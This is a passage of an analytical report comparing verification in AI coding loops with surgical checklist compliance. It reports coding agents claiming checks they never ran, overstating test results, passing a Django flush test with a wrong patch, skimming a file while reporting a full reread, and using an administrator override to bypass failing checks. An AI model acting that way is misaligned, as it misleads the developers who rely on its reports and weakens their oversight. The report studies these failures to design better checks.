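Tests that someone else wrote can also be wrong for the task. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, built a model judge to decide whether a coding task's tests match its written instructions. Given some worked examples, the judge recognised 79 per cent of the matching test suites, but 21 per cent of its approvals were wrong according to human annotators. Showing it the correct solution as well made it more willing to approve tests, so it recognised 87 per cent of the matching suites, but 24 per cent of its approvals were wrong.

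### A tester that cannot see the code

Hamdi and colleagues then had one model write the program and a model from another company test it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took each role in turn. The tester worked from the specification and could run the compiled program, but it couldn't read the source code or the coder's conversation, so it was less likely to inherit the coder's assumptions. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent the coder written feedback. Only the tester could approve a submission.

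This kind of outside check is still unusual. *Autonomous Research Agents* classed nine research systems as having a fully closed loop. Only one of them had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

In one attempt, Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material, and its results matched a known solution almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and other ways of dividing the material, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then found that moving the whole boundary sideways by the same amount gave the wrong movement in the middle, and Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark's own checks.

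All 170 attempts ended with the tester's approval, but 16 of the approved programs (9.4 per cent) were wrong. The figure was 27 per cent for agents that tested their own work, though they used different and mostly weaker models. In a closer comparison, the same two models wrote each program in a single attempt without running anything, and got 26 of 170 (15.3 per cent) wrong.

The task-by-task counts show where the improvement came from. In two of the tasks, the coder must derive the formulas for a Specht element, a triangular piece used to model thin plates.

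| | Two Specht tasks (20 attempts) | Other 15 tasks (150 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single attempt | 15 wrong | 11 wrong |
| Coder with separate tester | 15 wrong | 1 wrong |

On the other tasks the failures almost disappeared. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test either model working alone with the ability to run the code and more attempts to fix it, so some of the gain may have come from those advantages. On the Specht tasks the total number of failures didn't change. One of these tasks asks for a complete plate calculation, and the result depended on which model wrote the code. Astra's program was right in three of five attempts with or without a tester, and Fable's was never right. When another version of this task supplied the Specht formulas, all ten programs that the testers approved were correct.

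It isn't clear whether the testers misunderstood the formulas in the same way as the coders or wrote tests that were too weak. As testers on the task of deriving the formulas, the two models approved wrong programs in eight of ten attempts. Yet when the researchers asked each model to write tests for the same task in a separate experiment, every test accepted the reference program and rejected the deliberately faulty ones, which alone would suggest that the models could write adequate tests.

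## When an agent reports a check it did not make

A coding agent usually finishes with a written report on what it changed, what it tested and whether the task is done. The person who delegated the work may read nothing else. The report therefore works as a mark, though a looser one than RePro's 0 or 1, because the agent chooses which checks to mention and how to describe them. Sometimes a reported check never ran, ran on another version of the code, or showed less than the agent claimed.

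The studies below mostly compare agents' reports with logs of what the agents did. A mismatch shows that a report is false or unsupported, but not that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

### How often reports go wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session that had any, and kept the 435 that were within the study's scope. One author compared each report with the log of the work before it, and another verified the labels. They found that 162 reports (37.24 per cent) had at least one unfaithful claim, which is a claim that contradicts the log or goes beyond what it supports.

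Under the annotators' rules, a claim can be faithful even if nothing was tested. In one session, the agent reported that installing a project's dependencies had created a lock file, which lists the exact versions installed. The log shows that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but nobody looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. By the same rule, an agent that writes a function without testing it makes a faithful report if it says only that it wrote the function, but an unfaithful claim if it adds that it tested the function.

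The 37 per cent figure includes wrong counts and mistaken explanations of bugs as well as invented checks, so it is not the rate at which agents invent checks. It could be too low, because the total includes reports with claims that the annotators couldn't settle. It may not apply to other developers, since the people in SWE-chat chose to have their sessions logged.

In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 examples of inaccurate self-reporting from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They kept the claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3 per cent) overstated what the work had achieved.

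The first figure is a share of reports and the second is a share of claims already known to be bad, so multiplying them doesn't give the share of reports that overstate success. The second figure is also skewed towards problems that users notice. A developer soon finds out that a "fixed" program still crashes, but has little reason to question an invented test run if the code happens to work.

Four of the study's eleven subtypes bear most directly on checks:

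| Problem | Admitted claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreported its own actions | 13 (3.8%) | It listed a chart button among seven places that now had a tooltip, but had added only the supporting code there |
| The agent misreported a check's result | 21 (6.2%) | It kept only a summary line from a code checker's output and reported "All clean"; the line can also appear when there are errors |
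| The evidence came from another version | 12 (3.5%) | It reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version |
| The check established less than the agent claimed | 56 (16.5%) | It tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start; it hung |

Few cases in this set involve invented actions. More often, the agent did real work and ran a real check, but overstated what the check showed.

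Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log, guided by the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. When the same model was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its flags were correct. The published scores imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in this test, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and wrongly flagged about 40 other claims, including one about the lock file. The annotators and the detector may share some errors, which would inflate these scores.

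### Checks that never ran

The clearest evidence of missing checks comes from a task in which checking means opening a file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for instance in a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line unique to that file.

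The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't disclose the gap. Disclosure varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

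RePro avoids this failure by putting the code into the verifier's prompt. A verifier that has to fetch the files itself could pass a criterion without opening the file needed to judge it.

Other agents run a check and then change the code, as some of Hamdi and colleagues' agents did. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback they had received. The records contradicted six of the 42 reports on agents built from scratch. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished bug-repair program produced the required reports for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

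The delivered program may have behaved exactly as the agent reported. As with pre-charting, though, nobody had checked at the time of the mark.

In the other two contradicted reports, the agent had already received evidence against its claim. Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was complete and that every citation resolved. One round earlier, the judge had scored both example cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

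Wang and colleagues also found that the records contradicted three of the 19 reports from tasks that asked for an improvement to an existing agent. Across both kinds of task, all nine contradicted reports were claims of completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. Reports of partial completion or failure were therefore more reliable than claims of completion, although the numbers are small.

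A report can also accurately describe the wrong version of the code. In one task, GPT-5.5 described improvements to its program's input handling and file writing. Those changes were in its fourth version, but the benchmark had kept the third, which had scored higher on the example cases. In the third version, the relevant file was identical to the one the agent had started with. The agent may have described its latest code correctly, but the report would have misled anyone who used it to judge the delivered code.

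### A test that any flush would pass

A check can run on the right version and still establish less than it seems to. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, works through an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and "flushing" sends it on immediately. Django's commands write output through a wrapper around the real output stream, and the reported bug was that calling flush on the wrapper did nothing.

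A correct repair makes the wrapper pass the flush call on to the real stream. Qwen3-Coder-30B instead changed the wrapper's write function to flush the stream after every write, and left the flush function unchanged.

The official test writes "Working...", calls flush, writes "OK", and then checks whether the stream was flushed at any point. The table shows how many flushes reached the stream at each step.

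| Step | Original code | Qwen's patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Call flush | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Write "OK" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Python disposes of the wrapper | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test result | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Qwen's patch passed because each of the two writes caused a flush. The explicit call that the bug report was about still did nothing. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before that call, no flush reached the stream. The patch had also passed every other official check in the study, and the agent declared the bug fixed.

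The last step in the table shows another weakness in the test. Gao deleted the explicit flush call from the test, and the correct patch still passed, apparently because Python flushes the wrapper when disposing of it. Keeping the wrapper alive removed that extra flush. So even when the patch is right, a pass doesn't show that the explicit call works.

Someone watching the screen might never notice the fault, because Qwen's patch sends each piece of text as soon as the program writes it. A more practical problem is that the patch causes an error when the program writes to an output object that has no flush function. Django used to accept such objects.

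The test did run on the final code, and its result was accurate for what it checked. But the agent wrongly treated that result as proof that the requested operation worked. A nurse would make a similar mistake by confirming that a patient had received an antibiotic when the dose was from the day before.

This is one patch for one bug, and the study can't show how common such passes are. Gao chose its 31 original repair tasks because they were likely to show problems of this kind, and the agents used two fairly small models.

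### Tests that never reached their target

Sometimes the testing program crashes before it gets to the test. Gao records this result as UNKNOWN, not as a pass or a failure, because the test never ran.

In one case, Devstral Small 2 edited a Django function and used a name without importing it. Django's testing program calls that function during start-up, so the program crashed before reaching either of the two requested tests. Both results were UNKNOWN, yet the agent declared the bug fixed. When Gao used the original function during start-up and put the agent's version back before the tests began, both tests ran and failed.

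A similar edit to pytest, a Python testing tool, deleted a neighbouring function's return value. Pytest cannot start without that function, so all four checks came back UNKNOWN. When Gao restored the missing value, the requested test failed and the other three passed. This time the agent had not claimed success.

A test marked UNKNOWN may also be one that would have passed. Gao built an example in which a fault affected only the start-up, and the target test passed once it could run. A verifier limited to 0 and 1, such as RePro's, can't record the difference between a test that failed and one that never began. Gao found a worse error in one helper script, which could report "all tests clean" when no test had started because the machine lacked the program needed to run them.

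### What a passing run is worth

If agents' tests were good evidence, wrong submissions should be much rarer after a passing run. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this with ten models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request opened a new conversation and built on the code from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agent never learned the result. A silent miss is a submission that the agent hands in as complete but that fails the hidden tests for its own request.

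The agents ran tests before 97 per cent of submissions. Silent misses made up 8.6 per cent of all submissions and 8.3 per cent of those that followed a passing run. A passing run was therefore only about 1.04 times as likely before a correct submission as before a silent miss. The equivalent ratio for the introductions item in Copenhagen was 1.05.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed about 17 per cent of all failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the instructions or conflicted with them, which an agent could hardly have anticipated. The agents' own tests may also have helped them find and fix many faults before submitting their work. But after submission, a passing run of those tests adds very little information about whether the work is right.

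Cuadron and Gupta also compared 300 silent misses with 300 accepted submissions, using earlier runs of five models. An odds ratio below 1 means a behaviour was less common before misses than before accepted submissions.

| Behaviour before submission | Silent misses | Accepted | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the project's test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% | 1.44 (0.90–2.29) |
| Last test run passed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 1.33 (0.91–1.98) |
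| Last run passed and the agent claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% | 1.71 (1.21–2.42) |

The first two intervals include 1, so they show no clear association, and a strong protective one is unlikely. The third is entirely above 1, so a passing run followed by a claim of success was more common before misses. Claude Fable 5 contributes substantially to that result. For the other four models, the ratio calculated from the published percentages is about 1.44.

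None of this means that testing causes mistakes, since agents may test more when a request is hard, and hard requests produce more misses. A likelier problem is that agents tend to test what they wrote instead of everything the request asked for.

Narrow tests don't explain every miss. In at least 43 of the 300 misses, the agent's own test output included a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the last mention of that test still showed a failure. The agent submitted despite this evidence, and the counts don't show why.

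### Possible causes

Facey and colleagues could ask nurses why they ticked boxes, but researchers have less evidence about why coding agents report checks they did not make. The logs record what an agent did, and most explanations of its false reports remain hypotheses.

One possible explanation is that the agent has lost earlier context. Cuadron and Gupta traced a case in Cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. GPT-5.6 had written three decorators, which are labels that change how a function behaves, and each could register a command on its own. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to make the decorators work together. The agent looked for older behaviour to preserve, but because the decorators had arrived in the latest change, it concluded that there was no such behaviour and rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. The 41 application tests it could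 see passed, and it reported that implementation and validation were complete, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed.

The agent was in a similar position to the nurse at C&C who had to complete a chart for an operation she hadn't attended. But lost context can't be the whole explanation, because five other models, also in a new conversation, handled the same request correctly on their first attempt.

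Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of lost context more directly and found little. They took code that already contained a silent miss and gave the next request either in the same conversation or in a new one. Starting a new conversation raised the failure rate on that request by about 4 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and made no clear difference for Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6. They measured the code and not the accuracy of the reports, so the effect on false reports is still unknown.

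Telling the agent that verification had failed made much more difference. Given only that message and no details, the five models tested repaired between 29 and 45 per cent of their misses in one round. In those cases the agent could fix the fault but had not recognised it.

Evaluators may also encourage confident reports. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, had five language models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. When an agent's messages contained phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", the judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. On a measure of how well they separated false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even when given a five-item verification checklist or the full task specification. The judges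 included GPT-4o and o3-mini, and current models may do better.

Persuasive language doesn't fool every evaluator. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1 per cent of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result. Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 per cent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. Telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the customer's access may not explain the gap.

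If developers train agents on scores from judges like these, the agents could learn to claim success. The closest example is Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. Yang and colleagues report that during training it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Training can therefore reward claims of success, but Qwen-AgentWorld was predicting a system's responses, not reporting on its own work.

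For coding agents, the link between training and false reports is still a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour correct code and confident completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. In the 20,574 sessions they studied, inaccurate self-reporting became a larger share of the problems developers raised. But the overall rate of problems was falling, so false reports may not have become more common. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without feedback on the accuracy of their reports, and compare the agents' claims about the same tasks. Yang and colleagues propose such an experiment as future work.

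## Changes that make a mark depend on a check

Developers can make it harder for agents to skip checks without knowing why agents report checks they skipped, but telling an agent the rules doesn't seem to be enough. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, logged 64 incidents with a coding agent. In 31, the agent put speed ahead of verification, for instance by releasing code without testing it. In 19, it broke a rule that it could explain and had already been corrected for breaking. When he told it that something was broken for users, it used an administrator's override to bypass failing automated checks.

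These proportions come from one developer's log and may differ elsewhere. But a check doesn't bind an agent that can override it. Other developers and some hospitals have tried changing who makes the mark, what evidence it needs, what the form allows and who audits the result.

### A separate evaluator

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into the problem when its agents worked for hours on web applications. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a harness, the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. In one project, an agent expanded a short request for a copy of the claude.ai website into more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In later sessions, the agent built one feature at a time and changed that feature's mark to passing.

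Claude tended to mark features complete without testing them properly. It would test parts of the code but overlook that the feature didn't work for someone using the site. When the engineers gave it a tool for controlling a web browser and told it to test as a user would, it found and fixed bugs it had missed when reading the code. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) points out that Anthropic gives no figures for the improvement. Claude also couldn't see pop-up alerts through the browser tool, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

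In that harness the builder still marked its own work. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes one where a second agent, the evaluator, does the marking. Before each stage of the work, the builder and evaluator agree on what "finished" will mean. For one stage of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the running application and reports what is broken. It also scores the work on four broad qualities, and the work goes back to the builder if any score is too low.

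By Anthropic's account, the first evaluators found real faults, explained them away as minor, and approved the work, so the mark didn't depend on what the check had found. They also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read their logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote the prompt, repeating this for several rounds until the grading seemed reasonable to him. He still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

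He compared the full harness with a single agent on the same request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game he could play. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) report in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the program's unit tests had missed one bug the evaluator caught, in how the server matched web addresses to functions. They put the run at about six hours and $200, more than 20 times the cost of the single agent.

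The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Rajasekaran's character got stuck behind a wall it couldn't jump over. The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the harness also had a planning agent, which turned the one-sentence request into a 16-feature specification.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the evaluation to the end of the build. Building a music program took about four hours and $124. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, a fault that a builder checking its own work could easily have let through. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator couldn't judge whether the music was good. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model can't do a task reliably alone. Models have improved since then, so fewer web applications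 probably need one now.

### A pass that needs a run

A tool such as FaithDetector compares an agent's claims with the log after the agent has made them. Under a stricter rule, the loop would record a pass only once the log contains a successful run, as in Hans and Bilionis's workflow. The run also has to be of the final version. A loop could enforce that by storing the version of the code with each result and cancelling the pass after any edit. This would prevent the last edit from going unchecked, as it can in RePro and SimpleAgent, but tests would have to be repeated after every change.

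*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much running the code adds to reading it. In the task, an AI agent has already produced a research report and a code repository, and an auditor has to decide whether the code supports the report. The paper's system, ReAgent, first reads the code against each claim. It then runs the experiments and stores the command, settings, data and time with the results. It may correct a file path but not change the method, because running altered code would test a different program.

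The researchers established the right answers by verifying the problems that Claude models had flagged and rechecking the repositories where the models had found none. Of 96 repositories, 28 had a mismatch that a reader could find. In ten, a method worked differently from its description. In seven, information from the test data had leaked into training or tuning, and in four, the experimental settings didn't match the report.

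Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with OpenAI's general coding agent Codex and with Static-Audit, an existing auditing tool that they had adapted. All three used GPT-5.4. The published percentages imply these counts for the reading stage:

| System | Mismatched repositories flagged (of 28) | Consistent repositories flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

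Static-Audit caught every mismatch by flagging almost every repository. Codex passed 32 per cent of the mismatched repositories and 31 per cent of the consistent ones, so a pass gave no information about whether a repository was consistent. ReAgent passed 18 per cent of the mismatched repositories and 76 per cent of the consistent ones, which made it about 4.3 times as likely to pass a consistent repository as a mismatched one. A pass from ReAgent raised the chance that a repository was consistent from 71 to 91 per cent. But 16 of its 39 flags were false alarms, and in a verification loop each of those could lead an editor to change correct code.

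ReAgent read the code to judge whether it matched the described method, and was right for 78.13 per cent of repositories. It ran the code to judge whether the run supported the reported results, and was right for 90.63 per cent. The higher score doesn't show that running code is the better check, because the two judgements were different and the second was easier to get right by default. Only 33 repositories reproduced their results, so an auditor who always answered "no" to the second question would have scored about 66 per cent. ReAgent got both answers right for 70.83 per cent of repositories, and Codex for 35.42 per cent.

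Eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers had code that didn't match the report. An auditor who relied only on running the code would have approved all eight. A program that trains on its test data, for example, can reproduce its inflated score every time. ReAgent's reading stage caught seven of the eight. A logged run therefore protects well against invented results but poorly against wrong methods, so for a criterion such as the learning rate, somebody also has to trace the value. All the repositories came from one automated research system, and the proportions could differ for other agents' work.

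### Room for "not checked"

Often nobody can run the code. Shen and colleagues began with 188 repositories and set aside 92, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. ReAgent then failed to complete the experiments for 23 of the remaining 96. If a pass had required a completed run, about three in five of the original repositories would not have passed, whether or not their code was right.

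A form that allows only "pass" or "fail" handles such cases badly. Suppose a verifier can settle 80 of 100 criteria by reading the code, but the other 20 require running it, which the verifier can't do, and the code meets three-quarters of each group. If the verifier passes the criteria it can't settle, it reports 80 passes, five of them false. If it fails them, it sends the editor to repair 15 things that already work. With a third answer, it can report 60 passes, 20 fails and 20 criteria not checked.

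ReAgent has separate labels for mismatched results and blocked runs. One report claimed an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. But the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only part of the experiment and labelled the result "blocked". When Shen and colleagues scored the audit, they didn't count a blocked run as support for the claim. This seems the right way to use such a label, including Gao's UNKNOWN, because people can see what to fix but the label doesn't help the work pass. If it did, a verifier could get rid of every difficult criterion by calling it unchecked.

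Anthropic's simpler feature list marks every feature as "failing" at the start, so an untested feature counts against completion. At C&C, the Ontario hospital, a box honestly left blank was flagged to a nurse as a charting error. Staff there would probably avoid a "not checked" box too if ticking it triggered the same alert.

An honest answer is also useless if nobody has to act on it. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a concert app that was supposed to turn on its live features when a show began. The test plan had a box for trying this with a test show, and the box was correctly left empty, but nobody noticed. The feature failed during a real concert and took three fixes in thirty minutes to get working. To prevent the failure, the release would have had to wait until that box was ticked.

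The form can also control when people make a mark. Facey and colleagues propose putting each stage of the checklist on a separate page of the electronic chart, because the stages often happen hours apart. A nurse recording the first pause would then no longer see the debrief box. They haven't tested the idea.

The university hospital in Graz tried a stricter rule that let the coordinator tick a box only after someone had answered the question. *Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Sendlhofer, Mosbacher and colleagues, 2015) reports that staff completed 49 of the 135 forms they used in the first month of a pilot. Five months later, with a revised list, use of the form had risen from 77 to 99 per cent of operations, but staff completed only 2 of 129 forms.

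The researchers took the blanks as a sign that coordinators were following the rule. If so, the drop was a success, because the marks had begun to depend on the answers. But staff also told the researchers that some questions were unhelpful, and the researchers didn't assess how well staff used the checklist. The blanks may mean that people were recording honestly or that they had stopped asking the questions.

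### Observers instead of paperwork

Graz next changed who counted the forms. In February 2013, staff reported from memory that 81.7 per cent of the forms they had used over two days of operations were complete. That November, the hospital's quality department collected the forms itself and found 60.6 per cent complete. By the following June, the figure had fallen to 53.2 per cent. Some of the first drop may have been a real decline, since the figure kept falling after the method stopped changing. All three figures still measured only whether the forms were complete. Sendlhofer and colleagues also found that giving staff the results didn't change their behaviour.

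In Adelaide, the hospital replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran a training campaign, coached staff and made adjustments in response to their comments. Over five audits by direct observation, Brown and colleagues found that compliance rose from 3.5 to 63 per cent. The old paperwork audit could not have detected this improvement, because its figure was already 100 per cent.

The checks improved in Adelaide, at least while someone was watching. The project had no comparison hospital and changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the observation contributed. Staff said they felt the new process made patients safer, but that is weaker evidence than a fall in complications.

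In their later study, Sendlhofer and colleagues describe how observers who came to Graz in 2015 watched operations, spent three to five minutes telling the team what they had seen, and sent a written report to the heads of department. The observers gave a pause the top rating for the day if teams had done it properly more than 75 per cent of the time. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of top ratings rose from 53 to 81 per cent for the sign-in, from 33 to 59 per cent for the time-out and from 21 to 42 per cent for the sign-out.

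None of these rises was statistically significant, but each is based on fewer than 20 days of observation a year. Combined, top ratings went from 18 out of 49 to 28 out of 45, which looks less like chance, although ratings from the same day aren't independent. The written reports probably had little effect, since heads of department replied to only five of the 36.

Observers can also record whether anyone checked an item. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* (Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues, 2022), staff at eleven Swiss hospitals watched their colleagues and submitted 715 usable observations. They noted separately whether the coordinator read an item out, whether someone compared it with another source such as the patient's wristband, and whether another person confirmed it aloud.

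| Item | Read out | Compared with another source | Confirmed aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, before anaesthesia | 98% | 76% | 92% |
| Identity, before incision | 97% | 45% | 83% |
| Site of the operation, before incision | 84% | 32% | 71% |
| Allergies, before anaesthesia | 72% | 61% | 64% |

An observer who counted only spoken items would have recorded the identity check before the incision as done in 97 per cent of operations, but in more than half of operations nobody looked. Fridrich and colleagues had no figures from before the programme, so they didn't measure whether the feedback improved anything. They did show that hospitals can use their own staff to observe and give feedback. Each of the 74 observers needed a day's training. Feedback took three minutes or less in 96 per cent of the cases where observers gave it, and when they gave none, it was usually for lack of time.

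A hospital can measure compliance by watching a random sample of its operations. If watching doesn't change what teams do, a sample of 100 gives a figure accurate to within about ten percentage points. That would easily have been enough to distinguish 3.5 per cent from 100 per cent.

### Dropping the form

If nurses tick boxes falsely because the hospital insists on a complete record, the hospital could stop asking for one. Among other changes, Facey and colleagues propose removing the requirement to chart the checklist and the mandatory reporting of compliance. Teams would still go through the list aloud. WHO has always let hospitals choose whether to file the form, and C&C would lose little information, since its nurses recorded debriefs that hardly ever happened.

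If a hospital drops charting, teams may stop using the checklist without anyone finding out. Removing the pressure to report doesn't guarantee honest forms, since at Mbile, where nobody monitored the list, teams skipped the introductions and nurses ticked them anyway. The hospital would need another way to find out what its teams do, most obviously observation.

Adelaide's laminated form comes close to the proposal, because a reusable sheet can't stay in a patient's notes. Cushley, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Writing's on the wall*, describe an English hospital trust that put a redesigned checklist on the operating-room wall. Compliance reached 91 per cent for the sign-in and 94 per cent for the time-out, then 99 and 100 per cent in a second audit after further adjustments. Neither project tested what happens when mandatory reporting ends. Both had people measuring the result and a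 team that wanted the new list to work, which a hospital that simply abolished the form would lack.

### Evidence produced for show

People and agents can also produce the new evidence for show. Surgical teams may run a better time-out because an observer is in the room, and an agent can run a command just so that it appears in the log.

Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to test which tools an agent called instead of relying on what it wrote. This would catch an agent that falsely claimed to have searched the web, but not the behaviour described in *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, where Claude was supposed to reread a file. Claude opened the file each time but limited the command to 30 lines, and later to 15, then reported that it had reread the file when it had skipped about four-fifths of the text. This would have satisfied a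 rule that required only a logged read, so the rule has to specify how much of the file the agent must see.

Tests can also be for show, passing whatever the code does. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends putting all the tests behind one command that signals an error if any of them fails. This makes a failure harder to misreport, but it doesn't catch tests that are for show. freeCodeCamp's *How to stop letting AI agents fake their own tests* presents a tool that looks for such tests and labels them "vacuous". It uses mutation checking, which means planting a fault in the code and seeing whether the test fails. The tool has a separate label, "unvalidatable", and the tutorial warns against treating the two labels as variations of the same problem.

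Developers could use planted faults to test a verifier too. They could change the learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-5 in a copy of the code, ask the verifier to mark the criterion again, and repeat this with other faults. The share of faulty copies that it passes directly estimates P(mark | false), which developers can't work out from the finished column of passes. But the estimate holds only for faults like the planted ones. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, models whose tests caught every planted fault still approved wrong programs.

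## Which parts of the surgical record carry over to AI loops

Hospitals and AI developers have tried similar remedies, but that doesn't show that their marks go wrong for the same reasons. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The surgical checklist's results varied because some teams did the checks and others did not.
2. Features of the marking process led staff to mark checks that nobody had done.
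3. AI verification loops share those features.
4. AI loops will therefore produce empty marks, just as nurses made empty ticks.

The conclusion doesn't depend on whether skipped checks affected patients. Either way, nurses ticked boxes for debriefs that never happened, and a similar process could mislead an AI agent. The outcome studies might show how much harm false ticks do, but that is hard to establish in surgery, where a skipped introduction may hurt nobody. In a paper-to-code system, a false pass means by definition that the code fails a requirement.

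### What the trials can support

The trials only weakly support the idea that skipped checks explain the mixed results. Ontario's death rates are equally consistent with a checklist that has little effect and with one that staff neglected. Van Klei and colleagues found a low death rate among patients whose checklists were completed, but that may be partly because those patients were at lower risk to begin with. The best evidence comes from Haugen and colleagues, who linked particular checklist steps to fewer infections.

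Completion records often leave few incomplete checklists to compare with complete ones. In *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, staff had recorded 98.8 per cent of 5,145 checklists as complete, leaving 62 incomplete. If staff ticked items on some of the complete checklists without doing the checks, the two groups differ less than their labels suggest.

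Staff enthusiasm is another possible explanation. Peter Pronovost, who had shown that checklists could cut infections from intravenous tubes, doubted the eight-hospital results partly because the staff there had "bought in", according to Respectful Insolence's *Surgical checklists as a strategy to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009). Keen staff may do more of the checks, which would support the first premise, but they may also improve care in ways unrelated to the checklist.

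### Why staff tick the boxes

The studies of ticking are better evidence because the researchers watched people tick the boxes and asked them why. Facey and colleagues found that a nurse who left a box blank would get an error alert and then enter "yes" anyway.

Staff elsewhere often left items blank when the rules allowed it. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* describes gynaecological surgery at a hospital where the checklist was mandatory. The form reached the patient's chart in 93 per cent of cases, but only 22 per cent of checklists had every item ticked. That hospital counted a form as compliance, whereas the system at C&C, the Ontario hospital that Facey and colleagues studied, pushed nurses to answer "yes", and they did.

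The two hospitals differ in many other ways, and staff may have done a check but left its box blank. Empty ticks can also occur without pressure to complete the form. Aveling and colleagues saw plenty of them at Mbile, where nobody monitored the checklist. None of these studies changed one feature of the marking process while holding the rest constant. They provide good evidence that the process at C&C produced empty ticks, but they can't show how much each feature contributed.

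### Five conditions compared

The table breaks the marking process into five conditions that could produce empty or false marks, and compares the evidence for each.

| Condition | Surgery | AI | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker neither did nor saw the check | At C&C, alerts about blanks went to nurses who had not been in the room | RePro's verifier reads the code itself, but Smyth and colleagues found agents claiming full reviews of files they hadn't opened | Fails for RePro; holds for some agents' reports |
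| Work can proceed only after a pass | A C&C nurse said that nobody could complete a chart without a "yes" | In RePro, a fail leads to a repair, and the loop stops after four rounds anyway | Fails for RePro; untested for agents that mark their own work |
| Someone rewards the marks and nobody audits them | Ontario's health ministry considered compliance in funding decisions but didn't audit it | Advani found that AI judges favoured confident reports, but nobody has shown that training on such judgements causes false ones | Untested |
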